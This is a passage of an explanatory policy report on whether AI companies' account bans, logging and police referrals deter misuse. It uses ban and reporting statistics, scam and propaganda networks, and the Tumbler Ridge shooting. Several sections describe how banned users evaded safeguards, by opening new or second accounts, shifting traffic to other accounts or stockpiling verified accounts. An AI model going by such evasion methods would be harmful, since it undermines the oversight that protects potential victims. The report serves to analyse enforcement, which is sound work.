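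How much displacement a ban causes also depends on what the service would produce. Closing an account changes little if the model reliably refuses to make sexual deepfakes, because anyone who wants one already has to go elsewhere. If the model often makes them, as Grok did in January 2026, a ban takes away a working tool and gives the user a new reason to look for another.

A user who moves to a nudification service may still be traceable, because such services can hold account details and payment records. Police who seized the databases of booters (services that sell denial-of-service attacks) found data on more than 3 million accounts. A user who believed that police might one day read a nudification service's records would have reason to be careful there too. If he ran a model on his own computer instead, there would be no customer list to seize, and police would probably need a victim's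 complaint or access to his computer to find him.

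## AI companies' records and case reports: bans, logs and police referrals

AI companies publish some totals and case reports about the users they catch, which provide much better evidence about enforcement than about deterrence.

### What the companies count

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The table also includes figures for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and early 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), each from an earlier update. The figures for late 2025 come second-hand from an article for software developers, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

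| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic doesn't break down the total by rule broken, and most of the increase probably has little to do with revenge or sexual gratification. The company also bans people for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve. Its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes commercial networks that use thousands of accounts at a time. But two of those networks had only about 5,000 accounts each, so it would take many networks of that size to explain a rise of almost 10 million.

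OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives no total for bans, but it lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made 15,079 in the same period. These reports are more relevant to expressive misuse, since most people who upload or request child abuse material presumably want it for themselves. About 84 per cent of Anthropic's reports concerned files that matched known abuse material. Logging evidently did not deter the people who uploaded those files, though many may not have realised that the company scans uploads.

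The reports don't show how many people offend, because OpenAI may send several about the same user or file. They are also a poor guide to trends in offending. OpenAI sent 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as in a similar period of 2024, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), but better detection, more users and new ways to upload files could all have contributed to the increase.

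Governments are also requesting user data from OpenAI more often. They made 71 requests in the second half of 2024, 309 in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI doesn't publish alongside these figures how often it went to the police itself because a user seemed dangerous.

### Why a ban count doesn't measure deterrence

The number of bans depends on how many accounts break the rules and what share of them the company catches. Suppose 10 million accounts break the rules and the company bans 10 per cent of them. The next year, fear of a ban halves the number of offending accounts, and better detection lets the company ban half of those that remain. Bans rise from 1 million to 2.5 million even though misuse has fallen by half.

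The number of bans can also rise because banned users keep coming back. Someone who gives up after losing one account adds one ban to the total, while someone who returns nine times and loses every account adds ten. A company that made it harder to return might therefore report fewer bans.

Better measures would follow people instead of accounts. The table lists some that a company could publish.

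| Measure | What it would help to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of banned people found on a new account within three months | Whether bans keep people out | Misses those who return unnoticed or go elsewhere |
| Share of warned people who break the same rule again, compared with similar people who got no warning | Specific deterrence | Some may only have learned to word requests more carefully |
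| First violations per million users, before and after the company announces a tougher penalty | General deterrence | Detection may change at the same time |

A company could largely fix the last problem by running the same classifier over random samples of conversations from both periods. To compare motives, it would also need separate results for sellers and private users. OpenAI considers past violations when deciding penalties, so it must already keep some of the necessary records. Roblox's experiments with suspensions show that a platform can publish such results.

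Even a detailed study of banned accounts can be hard to interpret. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They rated 33 per cent of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of that year and 56 per cent in the second. They attribute the rise mainly to attackers using AI for more dangerous work, but accept that better detection may have contributed.

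The proportion would also rise if bans deterred less serious offenders. If 33 of 100 attackers were at least medium risk and 41 of the other 67 gave up, the 33 would make up 56 per cent of those who remained. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, and Guru and colleagues believe that the number of attackers is growing. But they chose accounts that they knew enough about to analyse, so we can't tell from their sample how many people stopped.

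### Do people who misuse AI for money stay away?

The companies' threat reports contain many examples of people who misused AI for money and didn't give up after a ban. If people with this motive are easy to deter, we would expect many of them to stop once they are banned.

Scammers, particularly those in large scam centres, "very often" try to start again after a company disrupts them, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). One centre, probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT for its fraud and for office work such as assigning desks and dormitory places. Some of its workers asked about the criminal penalties for online scams, so they had at least thought about punishment. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI describes a Cambodian network that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. A user who asked ChatGPT for tax advice gave their occupation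 as "scammer", which suggests that logging didn't worry them much.

A Russian propaganda operation that OpenAI calls Stop News also came back. OpenAI thinks a marketing company ran it for paying clients. OpenAI exposed it in October 2024 and banned more accounts linked to it the following year. By then the operation was making far fewer images with ChatGPT and was apparently using other companies' tools to make videos. Bans and publicity seem to have changed its methods without stopping it.

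Anthropic describes a platform that gave biologists access to Claude in countries the company doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. Anthropic also accuses Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of using Claude's answers to train its own models without permission. Anthropic says that after it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to others.

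At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made almost 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Someone who gets that much use from each account can accept the cost of replacing banned ones, as can the hypothetical seller who makes $10 on each deepfake.

In scam centres, the person using the AI may not be the one who wants the money. In *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), OpenAI reports that some users in another Cambodian network discussed detention, escape attempts and workers' debts. A ban can't deter a worker whose boss won't let him leave. It might deter the boss, but only if he loses enough money because of it. OpenAI says it made it harder for this network to regain access but doesn't report whether this kept the network out.

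These cases show that bans don't reliably stop profit-seekers, but they don't show how many people bans do stop, because someone who runs a small fraud and quits after losing his account doesn't become a case study. Suppose 1,000 people are tempted to commit fraud, fear of a ban stops 900 of them, and the company catches 30 of the other 100. If instead only 100 people were tempted and fear stopped none of them, the company might still catch 30. It would have 30 cases either way, and none would involve a person it had deterred.

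The same problem affects records of sexual deepfakes, and the reports don't allow a fair comparison between the two. Anthropic's report covers cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the copying of its models. It doesn't cover jealous former partners, and Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases over typical ones. The closest case to expressive misuse is perhaps a politically motivated hacker who attacked European parties and built a tool for exposing people's personal details. Anthropic may well see more organised groups return because it investigates them more closely.

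### Recent warnings, checks and rules

EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests* (2026), which reported on OpenAI's guidance in November, says that people who seek child sexual abuse material on ChatGPT may get a warning or a temporary suspension, and may permanently lose their accounts if they keep trying. This sounds milder than OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, in which the company says it bans people who try to make its models produce sexual stories about children, and reports them if they upload apparent abuse material. The two may be compatible if OpenAI reserves warnings for less serious or more ambiguous requests.

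An early warning fits the evidence from Google and the Australian experiments, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published results on what people do after a warning or suspension.

OpenAI also wants to identify people who use its models through other companies' apps. In *Build with child safety in mind*, it advises developers to link every upload to a user and to send OpenAI an identifier for that user with each request. Without that identifier, OpenAI may be able to trace a prohibited request to an app but not to the person who made it, so it could punish the developer while the offender continues.

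AI companies mostly ask for proof of age or identity in particular situations. Several estimate users' ages from their conversations and ask some for further proof, according to Semafor. Anthropic runs a verification programme for security professionals who want help with work that could also be useful to attackers, and it argues that only trusted users should have access to the most advanced biological capabilities. These checks are mainly meant to stop children, hackers and people who might build weapons, so a man who wants a fake nude image of a colleague might never encounter one.

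No company appears to have measured whether identity checks reduce misuse. They may not stop professional criminals. One group in Anthropic's threat report had built up a stock of verified accounts on trading sites and marketplaces.

A newer rule covers behaviour that hardly anyone engages in for money. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The ban applies only in extreme cases, and users may still get frustrated, write dark fiction or do research. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, so the rule may or may not protect anyone. The abuse takes place entirely within conversations the company can check, which is what matters for deterrence.

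The rule offers an unusually good opportunity to study expressive misuse because Anthropic announced it five weeks before it took effect. Anthropic could compare the amount of abuse before the announcement, during those five weeks and afterwards. A fall during the five weeks would suggest that people were responding to the announcement, since Anthropic couldn't yet have removed anyone under the rule, though some might have moved to another chatbot. The rule is only about three weeks old, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any results.

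### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The reason was "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described by Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*. OpenAI banned the account. It told the press that its staff had considered referring the case to the police but decided that the conversations didn't warrant it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy, company says* (2026). Under the policy OpenAI had published, it might refer a case if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others".

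Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI says it didn't know about until after the killings. Police had dealt with her several times before the attack, and she had been taken into custody under mental health law more than once.

The authorities say Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home on 10 February 2026. She then killed five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

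OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which was examining Van Rootselaar's devices and online activity. The company disclosed the second account later that month and announced "immediate steps", according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). It also loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the community for not telling the police.

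By April, OpenAI said it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This is firmer than the old policy, under which it "may" refer a case, and the harm no longer has to be serious and physical. But the risk must still be imminent, so it isn't obvious from the wording alone that OpenAI would report somebody eight months before an attack, although the company says it would have done so in this case.

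Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April, accusing them of failing to warn the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. In September, people who were at the school filed thirty more complaints in federal court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators considered the account a credible threat and recommended telling the RCMP. The newer complaints also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators to protect the company's public image.

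OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond that Lehane had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role. The company's earlier letter to the Canadian government also described the review differently, saying staff saw no credible and imminent planning. These allegations are about what OpenAI's staff knew and did, so the lawsuits may produce better evidence than either side's public statements.

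The ban didn't stop Van Rootselaar from using ChatGPT. The police already knew her, so a referral might have added the detail that made them act, or it might have changed nothing. By closing the only account OpenAI knew about, the ban also removed the company's best chance of noticing if her plans became more definite. When a company thinks someone may be dangerous, a ban without a referral can leave everyone with less information about that person.

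### From a log to an arrest

Logs can help punish people whom logging did not deter. When an AI company reports child abuse material, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children reviews the report and sends it to the police. The police can also ask the company for a suspect's records. OpenAI's policy is to disclose user data in response to valid legal demands, or when it believes that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

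In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 209 of 309 requests, covering at most 392 accounts. It disclosed data in response to one of the ten emergency requests. These numbers are very small for a service as large as ChatGPT, but they exclude the much more numerous reports about child abuse material.

The companies' totals don't include arrests or convictions, so they don't show how often a log leads to punishment. An arrest wouldn't show that logging deters people either. Any records that AI services kept of James Strahler's activity didn't stop his harassment. A conviction like his will make other people more afraid of AI companies' logs only if they learn that the logs helped to catch the offender.

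### Wrongful bans and lost privacy

Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If all of those were mistakes, it wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts. The total could be higher, because only about 3.5 per cent of bans led to an appeal. If the other bans were wrong just as often, the total would be 1.2 million. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, since innocent people have more reason to appeal and people who run thousands of accounts may not bother, although some innocent people don't appeal either.

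Mistaken bans by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, show how such errors can harm users. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Camille Hanson ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers until Meta accused her of fraud and rejected her appeal. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent Meta identity documents but made no progress until The New York Times intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

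Meta told the newspaper that its new AI tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10 per cent more violations. It also said its older tools were responsible for the five bans the newspaper had asked about. Even if the new tools are better on average, someone falsely accused of child exploitation still needs a person who can correct the mistake.

Wrongful bans can also weaken deterrence, because people have less reason to obey a rule if they may be punished anyway. If the chance of a ban is 18 per cent for an offender and 1 per cent for an innocent user, offending adds 17 percentage points to the risk, so wrongful bans at that rate make little difference to deterrence. The main reason to avoid them is then the harm they do to innocent people.

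Mistaken referrals to the police can do more harm than mistaken bans, and they are hard to avoid when real attackers are very rare. Suppose 10 out of 100 million users are planning an attack. A classifier flags nine of them, along with 0.01 per cent of everyone else, about 10,000 people. If human reviewers correctly dismiss 99 per cent of the innocent people and refer all nine attackers, the police receive 109 names, of which about one in twelve belongs to a real attacker.

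If the company lowers its threshold, it catches the tenth attacker, but reviewers dismiss only 90 per cent of the innocent people, so the police receive about 1,000 innocent people's names instead of 100. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the police respond. A quick check of existing records might be justified if it prevents a massacre. But sending armed officers to 900 more homes could get somebody killed, and it would take up time the police need for the ten real threats.

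Wider referral also affects people whom nobody reports. Someone with violent thoughts he doesn't intend to act on may stop discussing them with a chatbot if he thinks the police might read the conversation, which for some people would mean losing a source of help. Kwon told Bond that OpenAI tries to identify warning signs while protecting users' privacy. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, thinks companies should be required to report violent threats rather than regulate themselves. A legal requirement would make it harder for companies to ignore a threat for the sake of their image, but it could also lead them to report almost everything to avoid being blamed later.

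Companies could also refer people who make sexual deepfakes of adults to the police. This might frighten the teacher who makes an image of a colleague much more than a ban would. But classifiers make many mistakes about such images, as the study of Grok's public replies found, and some users ask for pictures of themselves. Automatic referral would therefore send the police a lot of lawful sexual material. A company could instead keep the relevant logs for a limited time and hand them over when a victim complains and the police make a valid legal request. Far fewer innocent people would lose their privacy, but this wouldn't help a woman who never finds out the image exists.
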